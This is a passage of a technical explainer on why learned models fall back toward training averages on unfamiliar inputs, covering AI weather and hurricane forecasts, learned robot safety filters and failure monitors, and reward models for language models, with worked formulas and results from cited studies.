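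But the figures also fit a simpler explanation. If we subtract the mean error from each extreme, FourCastNet's hottest forecasts are about 0.46 K too cold and its coldest about 0.45 K too warm. Pangu-Weather's hottest are about 0.27 K too cold and its coldest about 0.19 K too warm. Both models seem to have a general cold bias and a temperature range that is too narrow at both ends. Because the weather nine days ahead is uncertain, ordinary shrinkage toward the average would narrow the range like this even in a stable climate.

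Some of the general cold bias after two days could come from a difference between two estimates of the atmosphere. The forecasts started from one weather centre's estimate, but Landsberg and Barnes measured the errors against another, ERA5, which the models had trained on. Pangu-Weather's mean error also shrinks between day two and day nine, although a steady pull toward the training climate should make it grow.

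Earlier work by Rackow and colleagues, which Landsberg and Barnes summarize, gives better evidence for a pull toward the average. Rackow's group ran three AI weather models in the climates of 1955, 2023 and a simulated 2049. The models were generally too warm for 1955, slightly too cold for 2023 and much too cold for 2049. A fixed offset between datasets wouldn't make the models too warm in one climate and too cold in another.

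Landsberg and Barnes also tested ACE2, an AI climate model that receives the carbon dioxide level as an input. It was 0.35 K too cold for 1996 to 2010, although its training data included years before and after that period. The bias was largest in the places and seasons that had warmed most. So a pull toward the training average can occur even on inputs well within the training range. A model with this bias can still produce realistic daily weather, because the bias is tiny compared with the difference between a cold day and a warm one. A model that had fully reverted to the average would predict no such difference.

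Landsberg and Barnes cite two 2025 studies, by Z. Zhang and colleagues and by Kent and colleagues, that both found AI models do worse than traditional ones on record-breaking events. This is consistent with the cyclone experiment, since a traditional model solves equations for air and heat that still apply at record-high temperatures.

### The hurricane forecasts of 2025 and 2026

AI models have nevertheless become some of the best tools for forecasting hurricanes. The US National Hurricane Center began using them in June 2025. According to eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), Google DeepMind's model makes three-day forecasts as good as earlier models' two-day ones, and it indicated a week in advance that Hurricane Isaias could form. Meszaros (2026) reports in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* that the model correctly predicted landfall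 in the western Florida Panhandle, while conventional models initially predicted Louisiana. Meteorologist Michael Lowry told her that it was "by far and away, the best performing computer model that we've ever seen".

This success is consistent with the experiment by Sun and colleagues. Isaias came ashore as a Category 2 storm, and decades of weather data contain many of those. Much of the praise is also for predictions of storm paths, which depend mostly on large-scale winds that are not rare. In the experiment, even the version trained without strong storms predicted paths about as well as the others.

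The training loss may explain part of the improvement in forecasts of strength. FourCastNet's developers used a form of squared error and Pangu-Weather's used absolute error, and both losses favour a single forecast in the middle of the possible outcomes. DeepMind trained its cyclone model on the *continuous ranked probability score*, which judges a whole set of scenarios. If $X$ and $X'$ are two scenarios drawn independently from the forecast and $y$ is the outcome, the score is

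$$E|X-y| - \tfrac12 E|X-X'|,$$

and lower is better. Suppose a storm is equally likely to stay at 990 hPa or deepen to 950. A forecast of 970 in every scenario scores 20. A forecast with half the scenarios at 990 and half at 950 scores 20 − 10 = 10, so training favours forecasts that include the severe outcome.

That should help with strong storms that resemble those in the training data. FourCastNet somewhat underestimated Category 5 storms even when trained on the full data, and Sun and colleagues suggest this kind of blurring as one explanation. But the new score constrains the forecast for an unprecedented storm no better than squared error does. DeepMind's model can produce 1,000 scenarios for a storm, but the loss doesn't ensure that any of them exceeds the training record by the right amount.

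The loss alone doesn't explain the differences between models, and the data can also understate extremes. Rice University's *AI weather models show promise for hurricane forecasts* describes a study of about 200 storms from 2020 to 2025, in which Pangu-Weather had larger errors for the most intense cyclones than a newer model, Aurora. The study compared both models with ERA5, which tends to underestimate the peak strength of storms, so even a model that learned ERA5 perfectly would underestimate it. Because this error is systematic, forecasters can measure it on past storms and adjust for it, but they can't do this for a kind of storm that has never occurred.

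The National Hurricane Center uses several models. Dan Brown, who heads its operations, told AFP that an individual model's forecasts can change wildly from one run to the next, and that specialists decide which models to trust and how to blend them. The specialists also use live aircraft and satellite measurements, so they would probably notice a storm that is already stronger than a model predicted. Forecasts of further strengthening are harder to check. If the specialists weight models by past accuracy, an AI model's large weight will reflect its accuracy on familiar storms, and they would need to reduce that weight for an unprecedented storm before the model's record includes errors on such storms.

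## Robot safety filters that judge scenes they have not seen

A robot arm may need a decision fifteen times a second, so engineers often place a *safety filter* between its controller and its motors. The filter checks every action the controller proposes and replaces it with a safer one if it predicts danger. Usually it changes nothing, so a filter that has failed on an unfamiliar scene can look just like one that has correctly found no danger.

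### A filter based on learned sensitivity

Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, built a filter for machines with a measurable danger signal that must stay below a limit, such as the temperature in a data centre. Let $c(s)$ be the signal in the current state $s$, $C$ the limit and $a$ the proposed action, which may have several components. The filter predicts that the signal will next be

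$$c(s) + g(s)^\top a.$$

The *sensitivity* $g(s)$ describes how strongly each component of the action changes the signal. Dalal and colleagues compute it from the state with a small neural network, which they train on the squared error of the predicted signal.

If the prediction is above the limit, the filter makes the smallest change to the action that brings it back to the limit. The new action is

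$$a^* = a - \lambda\, g(s), \qquad \lambda = \max\!\left(0,\ \frac{c(s) + g(s)^\top a - C}{g(s)^\top g(s)}\right).$$

When there are several danger signals, the filter computes $\lambda$ for each and corrects for the largest. This correction is exact if only one limit matters at a time.

Suppose the signal is 0, the limit is 1, the controller proposes an action of 0.8, and the true sensitivity is 3. The table shows what happens for different network outputs.

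| Sensitivity used by the filter | Predicted signal | Action executed | Actual signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (correct) | 2.4 | 0.33 | 1.0 |
| 1 (the average in training) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| 30 | 24 | 0.03 | 0.1 |
| −30 | −24 | 0.8 | 2.4 |

If the network falls back to its average, the filter does nothing and the signal goes far over the limit. An extreme output with the right sign is safer here, but the robot then barely moves.

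The average can also be lower than expected. For a single action component, the constant sensitivity with the lowest squared error is $E[g\,a^2]/E[a^2]$, where $g$ is the true sensitivity and $a$ is the action. This equals the mean sensitivity if the training actions are random, as they were for Dalal and colleagues. But careful human operators make small movements where the machine is sensitive, which lowers the constant. If half of the logged states have sensitivity 1 and actions of size 1, and the other half have sensitivity 3 and actions of size 0.2, the mean sensitivity is 2 but the best constant is 1.08. A filter that used 1.08 in the example would still let the action through.

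If the sensitivity is positive in some states and negative in others, the best constant may be close to zero. When the network outputs that constant, the filter calculates that actions barely affect the signal, so it does nothing until the signal is above the limit. It then divides by the near-zero sensitivity, which can produce an extreme correction. For example, if the signal is 0.2 over the limit and the sensitivity is 0.01, the filter changes the action by at least 20 whenever the proposed action would raise the signal further.

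Dalal and colleagues tested their filter on four simulated tasks that involved steering a ball or a spaceship inside walls, and recorded no violations in ten training runs per task. The same learning algorithm without the filter hit the walls often, even with a penalty for getting close to them. But the filter had learned from 1,000 episodes of random actions inside the same walls, so these tests included few unfamiliar states. Dalal and colleagues also found that training data with one fixed action per episode made the network's predictions more accurate but the filter worse. Low error on held-out data is therefore weak evidence that a filter works well, even close to the training data.

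### World models that imagine danger away

Newer filters use camera images and look further ahead. They rely on a *world model*, a network that compresses each image into a list of numbers, called a *latent*, and predicts how an action will change it. A classifier gives each latent $z$ a safety margin $\ell(z)$, which is negative if the robot has already failed. Leaving out a discount factor, the filter learns a value

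$$V(z) = \min\{\ell(z),\ \max_a V(z')\},$$

where $z'$ is the latent that the model predicts after action $a$. This is the smallest margin on the best future available. A car that is about to hit a wall and can no longer stop has a positive margin but a negative value. If the value after the proposed action is too low, the filter switches to a fallback policy that it has trained to stay safe.

The filter can fail because $z'$ is itself a prediction. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives the example of a simulated car that must avoid two areas, one of which it never entered in the training data. When the world model predicted the result of driving into that area, the next predicted image showed the car in a safe place instead. The filter therefore classified the area as safe. *Hallucination in World Models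 is Predictable and Preventable* (2026) defines such errors as outputs that are "fluent and visually plausible, yet decoupled from reality".

The model predicts a particular place for the car, not an average of all places, so it is not reverting to the optimal constant solution. Its behavior is closer to the cyclone forecasts that stayed within the range of storms in the training data. For a safety filter, this is about as bad as reversion, because most familiar states are safe.

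### Treating disagreement as a hazard

Seo and colleagues add an *ensemble*, a group of five or ten small networks with different starting weights, to their filter, UNISafe. Each member predicts the next latent as a Gaussian distribution. The filter measures how much the members disagree by taking the entropy (spread) of their combined distribution and subtracting the average entropy of the individual ones. For two members with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ and means a distance $d$ apart, in one dimension, this works out as

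$$u = -\log\frac{1+e^{-d^2/4\sigma^2}}{2}.$$

The disagreement $u$ is 0 if the means coincide, 0.38 if they are two standard deviations apart, and never more than 0.69. Because $u$ depends on $d/\sigma$, differences between the means that are small compared with the expected noise barely raise it.

Seo and colleagues choose a threshold $\epsilon$ using recordings held out of training. For a task with 100 such recordings, they find the level in each recording that 95% of its steps stay below, and set $\epsilon$ to the 96th smallest of these levels. A new recording of the same kind then has at least a 95% chance that no more than 5% of its steps exceed the threshold. This limits false alarms on familiar data but doesn't guarantee that the filter will catch any given share of unfamiliar steps.

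The filter treats a step above the threshold as a failure by replacing the margin with

$$\min\{\ell(z),\ \kappa(\epsilon-u)\},$$

where $\kappa$ is a positive constant. The robot therefore learns to steer away from unfamiliar situations before it reaches them. Switching the module off in unfamiliar states, as the climate modellers did with their corrector, would make no sense here, because the robot would then carry out the risky action. If even the fallback action causes too much disagreement, the robot halts and waits for a person.

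In one test with the simulated car, the training data contained 1,000 drives, none of which entered the dangerous area. UNISafe recognized 95% of the unsafe states and 93% of the safe ones. When Seo and colleagues raised the threshold by 0.3, it recognized only 43% of the unsafe states. Another detector, which checked only whether the predicted latent looked familiar, recognized 56%, presumably because hallucinated states look familiar.

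The ensemble helped most when the training data contained few failures. In another test, when all the training drives were safe, the average of the accuracies on safe and unsafe states was 84% with the ensemble and 50% (chance level) without it. After Seo and colleagues added 500 random drives, some of which ended in failure, both versions reached 97%.

They also tested a simulated arm that had to pull out the middle block of a stack of three without dropping the top one.

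| Filter | Success | Failure | Out of time | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| World model only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe with a measure that doesn't separate out noise | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

Researchers tested UNISafe on a real robot arm by replaying 50 recorded games of Jenga in which the tower had collapsed. The tower collapsed in 82% of the replays with the world model alone and in 8% with UNISafe. Because the test used only games that had ended in a collapse, it couldn't show how often the filter would interfere with a good move.

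### Needless stops

The last row of the table has the fewest failures, but also fewer successes than using no filter. UNISafe had a similar problem with another controller that had learned the block task by imitation. Failures fell from 44% to 15%, but timeouts rose from 4% to 28%, so most of the failures it prevented became unfinished attempts. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) saw UNISafe stall a simulated arm that had to place a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. The ensemble repeatedly flagged the situation as unfamiliar, and the fallback policy kept taking over.

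Cao and Bansal point out that an unfinished attempt does less harm than a broken vase, because the robot can try again. That is true of a robot arm on a table, but a car that stops in a motorway lane creates a new danger.

Some needless stops happen because the filter never receives the relevant information. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) compared three filters on a simulated ball steered through a maze with a randomly placed block. The first used the world model's latent, the second used a world model also trained on safety labels, and the third had its own image encoder trained only on safety labels. They set each filter's threshold to accept about 2% of dangerous actions.

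| Filter | Safe actions refused | Dangerous actions involving the block accepted | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% | 72% |
| World model's latent | 30% | 15% | 39% |
| World model trained with safety labels | 32% | 12% | 32% |
| Separate safety encoder | 16% | 3% | 72% |

The first two columns come from recorded actions. The last comes from live runs, in which the third filter used a slightly different classifier. With that filter, the ball reached as many goals as it did with no filter, and the share of runs that ended in a collision fell from 48% to 7%.

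The world model's encoder had discarded almost all information about the block. Mootz and colleagues made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same action was dangerous in one scene and safe in the other. The first filter gave the same result for both scenes in every pair, refusing the action in 484 pairs and accepting it in 116. Without the block's position, the filter can at best estimate the average danger over all the places where the block might be, which is again the conditional expectation. No threshold can separate the two scenes, and a stricter one only adds refusals. At a miss rate of 0.2%, the filter refused 67% of safe actions.

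The filter still met its overall target of 2%, because most of the dangerous actions involved only the walls. A developer who checked only the overall rate would not have noticed that the filter missed 15% of the dangers from the block. Sensors can cause the same problem. According to Mootz and colleagues, *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) showed that these filters fail when the latent representation lacks the information that matters for safety. The paper's experiments added infrared and touch sensors to an ordinary camera.

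### When every member of the ensemble agrees

An ensemble can't recover missing information if all its members use the same latent, as they do in UNISafe. Each member would make the same prediction with or without the block. Members can also agree because they have all reverted to the average. Suppose five networks estimate the sensitivity in the first example, and all fall back to 1 on a strange scene. All five would then predict that the signal will reach 0.8, when it actually reaches 2.4.

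The measured disagreement could shrink even before the members' predictions coincide. Kang and colleagues found that networks trained with a Gaussian likelihood predicted larger variances on unfamiliar inputs, and UNISafe's members train with this loss. In the two-member formula above, tripling $\sigma$ while keeping the means the same distance apart reduces the disagreement from 0.38 to 0.05. Seo and colleagues' good results suggest that the disagreement didn't shrink much in this way in their tasks, but it could on inputs further from the training data.

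In *Biased Dreams* (2026), Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues found something similar in world models for four simulated bodies, such as a running cheetah. They had the models predict 50 steps ahead from familiar and unfamiliar states. From unfamiliar states, the ensemble's disagreement started high but soon fell to the level for familiar ones, while the error in the predicted body positions kept growing. The predicted movements seemed to drift toward patterns common in training. The models also predicted higher rewards than the same actions earned in the simulator. But in one example with a model that used body positions and speeds instead of images, the predictions became unstable and the disagreement stayed high.

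Berger and colleagues describe their evidence for the drift as qualitative, and the model drifted toward a common running pattern rather than a single constant. Still, the ensemble members agreed for much the same reason as in the sensitivity example, because the model had replaced an unfamiliar situation with a familiar one. UNISafe has some protection against this because its value is a minimum over time, so an early alarm still counts if the disagreement later fades. But if the disagreement at the first imagined step is below the threshold, later steps may never reveal the error.

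Training an ensemble well can remove disagreement among its members. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) considers a question whose answer depends on a hidden coin flip that the available data contain no information about. The best prediction is 50–50, and every well-trained member learns to give it. In ensembles of eight networks, disagreement fell from 0.231 early in training to 0.00035 at the end, while the true uncertainty about the coin's effect stayed at 0.368.

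That theorem assumes that training determines the right hedge for the question, but a fixed set of robot recordings doesn't determine it for scenes far from those recordings. Young analyses a closer case, linear models with more weights than training examples. Disagreement between these models comes entirely from their random starting weights, and doubling the scale of those weights doubles the spread of the predictions even though the data are the same. Setting the threshold on held-out recordings can adjust for such a change in scale, but it can't restore disagreement that has vanished.

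Larger networks may make the problem worse. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) found that when each member of an ensemble is itself an ensemble, the members disagree less, even far from the training data. We would expect this from averaging, since the average of 100 independent predictions has a tenth of the spread of a single prediction. The paper also found a similar effect as ordinary networks got wider. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) found that graph neural networks in an ensemble agreed even on shifted data where their errors grew.

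### Checking predictions against the next image

Ensemble members can also agree on a wrong prediction when nothing looks unusual. Cao and Bansal added a slippery patch on which a simulated car moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. The members' disagreement stayed below UNISafe's threshold until the car crashed. A novelty detector for images would probably have missed the patch too, because it changed the effect of the car's actions rather than the look of the scene.

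Their own filter measures its prediction error by comparing each predicted latent with the one computed from the next camera image. It then uses the lowest safety value among all latents within some radius of the new prediction. The radius grows when recent predictions have been poor. The filter aims for a radius that covers 80% of the errors by adjusting a tolerated miss rate. Each error outside the radius lowers this rate by 0.04 and each error inside raises it by 0.01, so the two balance at one miss in five. A cap on the radius keeps the filter from including states that make no physical sense.

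Cao and Bansal tested this in 480 runs with a real arm throwing a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. When the camera images lagged by ten frames, their filter rescued twice as many failing throws as the best competing filter. An ensemble can miss an error when all its members have reverted to the average, but this method can still detect it because it uses evidence from the real world. However, it can respond only after a prediction has gone wrong, which is too late if the first mistake breaks something. It also can't detect errors in anything the encoder has dropped.

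*Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) trains the filter with disturbances to the latent state to prepare it for changes. When tape was stuck to a robot's spatula, this filter improved the success rate more than an ordinary filter, which sometimes intervened too late because its predictions were too optimistic.

### Failure warnings for robots that follow instructions

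*Vision-language-action models* turn camera images and a written instruction directly into robot movements. Several recent monitors warn when a robot controlled by one is about to fail, which is easier than finding a safe replacement action.

Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, covered part of the camera image with a black rectangle, and the robot's success rate fell from 57% to 17%. They then trained a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, to recognize the steps shortly before a failure. They measured the probe by *AUROC*, the probability that it scores a random step from shortly before a failure higher than a random other step, which is 0.5 by chance.

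| Monitor | Image problem | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | Black rectangle, as in its training | 0.972 |
| Probe | Shifted camera image | 0.689 |
| Disagreement between actions | Black rectangle | 0.496 |

Disagreement here means differences between the actions one model proposes for slightly altered copies of an image, so this isn't a test of ensembles. Still, a robot that steadily repeats the wrong movement would produce little disagreement, either across altered images or between ensemble members. The 0.972 figure is probably too high, because the probe's training and test episodes started from the same simulated scenes.

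The probe also averaged 3.32 warnings per episode when the images were normal. Some of these may have been justified, because the robot failed in 43 of 100 episodes with normal images. But if every warning stopped the robot, it would stop about three times per episode.

Other monitors need no examples of failure. *Progress Probes $P^2$* (2026) learns from successful demonstrations how far along a task should be at each moment, and raises an alarm when the robot's progress deviates from this. It reached an AUROC of 0.788 in simulation and 0.78 on real tasks. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) combines the Mahalanobis distance of the model's features from the training data with a check of whether successive movement plans agree where they overlap. A robot that had reverted to an average movement would probably pass the agreement check. The distance check might also miss it if the model's features had shrunk,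 as Müller and Hein found for image classifiers.

In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Bhatt, Scheutz and Topcu (2026) test whether a monitor's stated error rates hold on new tasks. Their probe comes with upper limits on the rates of missed failures and false alarms. These limits held in up to 86% of runs on tasks absent from the probe's training data, compared with at most 21% for the other monitors they tested.

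## Reward models asked about things they do not know

A robot's safety filter can fail because its latent leaves out something the camera captured. A reward model receives the whole question and response, but it may still lack the facts it needs to judge them. When it scores a biography of an obscure chemist, for example, it may have no information about whether she was born in Lyon or Lille. Before asking whether its score then falls back to the average, we need to define an average score, which depends on the training loss.

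### Mean scores and ties

Some developers train reward models with squared error on ratings, such as helpfulness from 0 to 4. The best constant output is then the mean rating. More often, they train on comparisons, in which a rater sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Under the *Bradley-Terry* model, the probability that a rater prefers response $y_w$ to response $y_l$ for prompt $q$ is

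$$\sigma\big(r(q,y_w)-r(q,y_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $r$ is the score. The loss is the cross-entropy for the rater's actual choice. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes, only the gap between the scores matters. If we add a constant $c$ to both, it cancels:

$$(r(q,y_w)+c)-(r(q,y_l)+c)=r(q,y_w)-r(q,y_l).$$

A model that ignores its input gives both responses the same score. The gap is 0, the predicted probability is 50%, and the loss is $\log 2\approx0.69$ per pair, whether the shared score is 0, −3 or 1,000. Every constant is therefore an optimal constant solution, and reversion means that the responses tie. The loss does not determine the tied score, which depends on incidental details of training. For example, a bias added to every score doesn't change the gap or the loss, so gradient descent leaves it at its starting value.

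Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) point out in *Poolwise* that the constant can also differ from prompt to prompt, and they list which uses of the scores this affects. The table covers three uses from their list, plus reinforcement learning. Its last column gives the effect of a tie.

| Use of the scores | If one prompt's scores all rise equally | If all responses to a prompt tie |
|---|---|---|
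| Choosing the best response to a prompt | No effect | The choice is arbitrary |
| Reinforcement learning that compares each response with the average for its prompt | No effect | The prompt provides no training signal |
| Blocking responses below a fixed threshold | More may pass | All pass or none do |
| Keeping the top 30% of responses to many prompts | The filter may keep more of them | The filter keeps all or none, except at the cutoff |

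Squared error does not leave this freedom. For $n$ responses to one prompt, let $e_j$ be the score of response $j$ minus its rating, and $\bar e$ the average of these errors. Then

$$\frac1n\sum_j e_j^2=\frac1n\sum_j(e_j-\bar e)^2+\bar e^2.$$

Like the Bradley-Terry loss, the sum on the right depends only on differences between responses. The term $\bar e^2$ pulls the prompt's mean score toward its mean rating. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained small reward models with and without that term, then used each to select the top 30% of responses to 1,123 new prompts. The larger model's selections had an average rating of 3.35 with the term and 3.23 without it, compared with 2.85 for a random selection. The model without the term ranked responses to the same prompt slightly more accurately (76.1% against 75.3%), so anyone choosing between the two by the usual accuracy test would have picked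 the worse filter.

The raw score of a model trained on comparisons is also a poor guide to whether a response is correct. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) converted one such model's scores to probabilities with $\sigma$ and got 0.90 where the true rate of correct answers was 0.47. Part of the problem is the data. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) note that a rater comparing two poor options can call them equal but can't say that both are poor. Their method collects ratings instead, but it applies squared error to the *ranks* of the scores, so adding a constant to every score still doesn't change the loss.

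A reward model gives two responses the same score only if it has lost every signal that distinguishes them, including signals unrelated to truth. According to *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026), if inattentive raters default to favoring familiar formats or concise answers, Bradley-Terry scores can represent that habit perfectly. A reward model with no information about the chemist may therefore still score the shorter biography higher.

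A reward model's accuracy doesn't show whether it scores two responses about equally, because accuracy records only which response scored higher. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), a reward model agreed with a reference model on only 58% to 62% of pairs that included a response outside the range of its training data. Agreement would be 50% if every pair tied and ties were broken at random, so the low figures could come from near-ties. They could also come from large score gaps that often favor the wrong response.

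Odd inputs also don't always get middling scores. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski paired responses with the wrong prompts, the scores from six released reward models fell by an average of 1.1 to 3.7 standard deviations. The models had learned to recognize a response that doesn't answer the question, so this result doesn't show how they score responses that depend on facts they never learned.

### The best guess for unfamiliar examples

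Developers usually make a reward model by *fine-tuning* a pretrained language model, or training it further on a smaller dataset. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) studied how such models handle questions beyond the pretrained model's knowledge. Katie Kang also led the 2023 study of reversion in image and text networks, most of which had no comparable store of knowledge.

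Their hypothesis is that fine-tuning works differently on familiar and unfamiliar examples. If the pretrained model already connects a question with its answer, fine-tuning can easily build on the connection. If it doesn't, the model can still reduce its loss by learning what kind of answer unfamiliar questions tend to have. The best guess of this sort is

$$P_{\text{unf}}=\arg\min_{P}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{unfamiliar}}L(P,s_i),$$

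where $s_i$ is the label or reward for example $i$. This is the formula for the optimal constant solution with the familiar examples left out. Suppose 80% of a reward model's training examples are familiar and half of those are correct, while the other 20% are unfamiliar and all incorrect. The mean label is 0.4, but the best guess for an unfamiliar example is 0.

Kang and colleagues tested this with Llama 2 7B, a language model from 2023. To measure how unfamiliar a trivia question was, they had the pretrained model answer it 12 times and counted the wrong answers. They then fine-tuned one copy to answer "I don't know" to every question with more than six wrong answers. They fine-tuned another copy with the same number of "I don't know" labels, but spread them over familiar and unfamiliar questions alike. A model that fell back to the average of the whole training set would have behaved the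 same way in both cases. Instead, the first copy said "I don't know" more often as questions became less familiar, while the second copy's rate didn't change with familiarity.

A multiple-choice experiment gave a similar result. When the correct answers to unfamiliar training questions were split equally between B and C, the predictions for unfamiliar test questions approached 50% for each. Half of the training questions were familiar, with answers spread evenly over A to D, so B and C were each the correct answer to only 37.5% of all training questions.

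With reinforcement learning, the best response to an unfamiliar question depends on the rewards. In one version of the multiple-choice test, a correct answer earned +2, a wrong one −3, and abstaining also −3. A random guess among four options then earns $0.25\times2-0.75\times3=-1.75$ on average, which is better than abstaining. The model increasingly guessed on unfamiliar questions. When abstaining earned 0 instead, it increasingly abstained.

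Kang and colleagues trained Llama 2 as a reward model to predict 1 for a correct answer to a question and 0 for an incorrect one. Half of the answers to familiar questions were correct. The answers to unfamiliar questions were all correct in one training set and all incorrect in another. In tests on familiar questions, both models predicted higher scores for correct answers than for incorrect ones. As questions became less familiar, the predictions for correct and incorrect answers alike approached 1 after training on the first set and 0 after training on the second. The first model would therefore give a high score to almost any claim about an obscure subject.

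Unlike the photographs and simulations in which inputs lay outside the training data, these test questions came from the same sources as the fine-tuning questions. The fine-tuning set therefore contained plenty of unfamiliar questions, and the loss constrained the model's predictions for them. If all the model can use is the fact that a question is unfamiliar, its best prediction is the average label among unfamiliar questions, which is a conditional expectation. Kang and colleagues deliberately exclude kinds of input missing from the fine-tuning data, for which they expect nonsensical answers. A developer who carefully labels obscure trivia has therefore not chosen a default for computer code or for a language absent from the fine-tuning set.

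### Conservative reward models

Kang and colleagues used this finding to reduce false statements in longer texts. They trained Llama 2 7B to write short biographies and plot summaries of books and films, with a reward of +2 for each true fact and −3 for each false one. An automated system called FActScore splits a text into separate facts and checks them against retrieved documents, but it was too slow and expensive to run throughout reinforcement learning, so they trained reward models to imitate it.

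The two reward models in the comparison learned from responses to the same prompts, with 10,000 labelled examples each per task. GPT-3.5 wrote the responses for the *standard* one. Because GPT-3.5 was a stronger model than Llama 2, many of its statements about obscure people were true, although Llama 2 could not verify them. A reward model built on Llama 2 can learn from such data that unfamiliar claims tend to be true.

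Llama 2, fine-tuned on the task, wrote the training responses for the *conservative* reward model. Its responses about unfamiliar people tended to contain made-up claims, which FActScore labelled false. The reward model was built on the same pretrained Llama 2, so the topics unfamiliar to it mostly had low labels. Nobody had to identify the unfamiliar examples or change any labels. On new samples, the standard reward model greatly overestimated the rewards for unfamiliar topics, but the conservative one did not.

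The table gives the average share of true facts in the finished models' texts.

| Training | Biographies | Plots |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Reinforcement learning, standard reward model | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Reinforcement learning, conservative reward model | 0.64 | 0.80 |

The two models trained with reinforcement learning produced about the same number of true facts, but the one with the conservative reward model produced far fewer false ones. It therefore didn't raise its share of true facts just by writing less. When asked about *Sam and Friends*, an early puppet show, the supervised model invented a yellow dog and his owner Jimmy. The conservatively trained model correctly said that the show had puppets, but described it as a series of short films instead of a television show.

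To see why overestimates do more harm than underestimates, suppose that a claim is true with probability $p$. Including it earns $2p-3(1-p)=5p-3$ on average, which is positive only if $p$ is above 0.6. If claims about obscure people are true 30% of the time, each one really earns −1.5. A reward model that rates them 80% likely to be true assigns +1, so reinforcement learning teaches the language model to add such claims, and then to add more of them. A reward model that rates them 20% likely assigns −2, and the language model learns to leave them out. An underestimate can also remove a claim that was true, but the loss stops there, since leaving something out earns 0. (A system can also be pessimistic later, by marking down uncertain scores when it selects responses.)

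All of this holds only if leaving information out is harmless. A medical assistant trained with a reward model that gives lower scores to every unfamiliar statement may learn to omit a warning about a rare drug interaction, which could do more harm than a false detail elsewhere.

The experiment also changed two things at once. The conservative reward model had lower labels on unfamiliar topics, but it also learned from text similar to what it would later score, while the standard one learned from another model's writing. Some of the improvement may come from that similarity. The trivia experiment, which changed only the labels, makes it likely that the labels matter, but it doesn't show how much of the rise from 0.54 to 0.80 they explain. Training a reward model on GPT-3.5's responses, with the labels lowered for topics unfamiliar to Llama 2, would have separated the two explanations.

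### Newer reward models on harder questions

Llama 2 7B is an old, small model. In tests, newer reward models still overrate answers to difficult questions, though not always by falling back to an average.

Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, studied *process reward models*, which score each step of a solution. Developers often read these scores as the probability that the solution will end in a correct answer. To check this, Park and colleagues had language models complete partial solutions many times and counted the successes. They used MATH500, a set of problems similar to the reward model's training data, and the harder AIME competition problems. The main reward model in the test was too optimistic on both. Its *calibration error*, roughly the average gap between predicted and actual success rates, was larger on AIME for five of the six language models.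 With solutions by Qwen-2.5-7B, for example, it rose from 0.10 to 0.35. (The exception was the weakest model, for which it fell from 0.28 to 0.24.)

Falling back to the training average could explain some of this, because an average based on easier problems would be too high for AIME. But many of the errors were close to 1.0, which means that the reward model made an extreme prediction, almost certain success, when the solution almost never succeeded.

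The optimism matters when a system uses the scores to decide how many attempts to make at a problem. If one attempt succeeds with probability $p$, a 99% chance of at least one success takes about $\log(0.01)/\log(1-p)$ attempts, which is 1 for $p=0.99$ and 44 for $p=0.1$. With the raw scores, the system made about one attempt per problem, and the smallest Llama model solved 23% of the MATH500 problems. It solved 48% when it always made 64 attempts and the reward model picked the best.

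Park and colleagues fixed this by changing the loss. They note that squared error leads a model to predict the conditional mean, which is too high for every problem whose true chance of success is below it. They retrained the reward model's output to predict quantiles and used the 10% quantile, which the true chance should fall below only one time in ten. The same Llama model then solved 46% of the problems with about two thirds of the attempts. This method also makes a reward model conservative, and it doesn't depend on who wrote the training responses. The calibration error on AIME fell below 0.1 for all six language models, but these models rarely solve AIME problems, so almost any low prediction would have done well.

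Process reward models are still often poorly calibrated and too optimistic, according to *Distributional Process Reward Models* (Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald, 2026). The paper's correction improves calibration substantially, but only for reward models that already rank solutions reliably.

Agnihotri and Kapoor show how a default can come from a very small dataset. They built a judge on a 27-billion-parameter language model and adjusted its probabilities with two numbers, fitted to 1,024 answers to mathematics problems. The judge's probabilities were slightly too low while they used it to train a small model on ordinary problems. On problems the small model mostly failed, the judge's probabilities were too high, averaging 0.28 when 17% of the answers were correct.

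The judge had not reverted to a constant, because it still scored a random correct answer above a random wrong one 89% of the time. A change in the base rate could explain much of the error. Of the 1,024 answers, 36% were correct. If the judge's evidence means the same thing on hard problems, the odds that an answer is correct should shrink by a factor of

$$\frac{0.17/0.83}{0.36/0.64}\approx0.36,$$

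so a prediction of 50% should become 27%. Agnihotri and Kapoor propose refitting the two numbers on about a hundred labelled hard answers, which would make this kind of correction.

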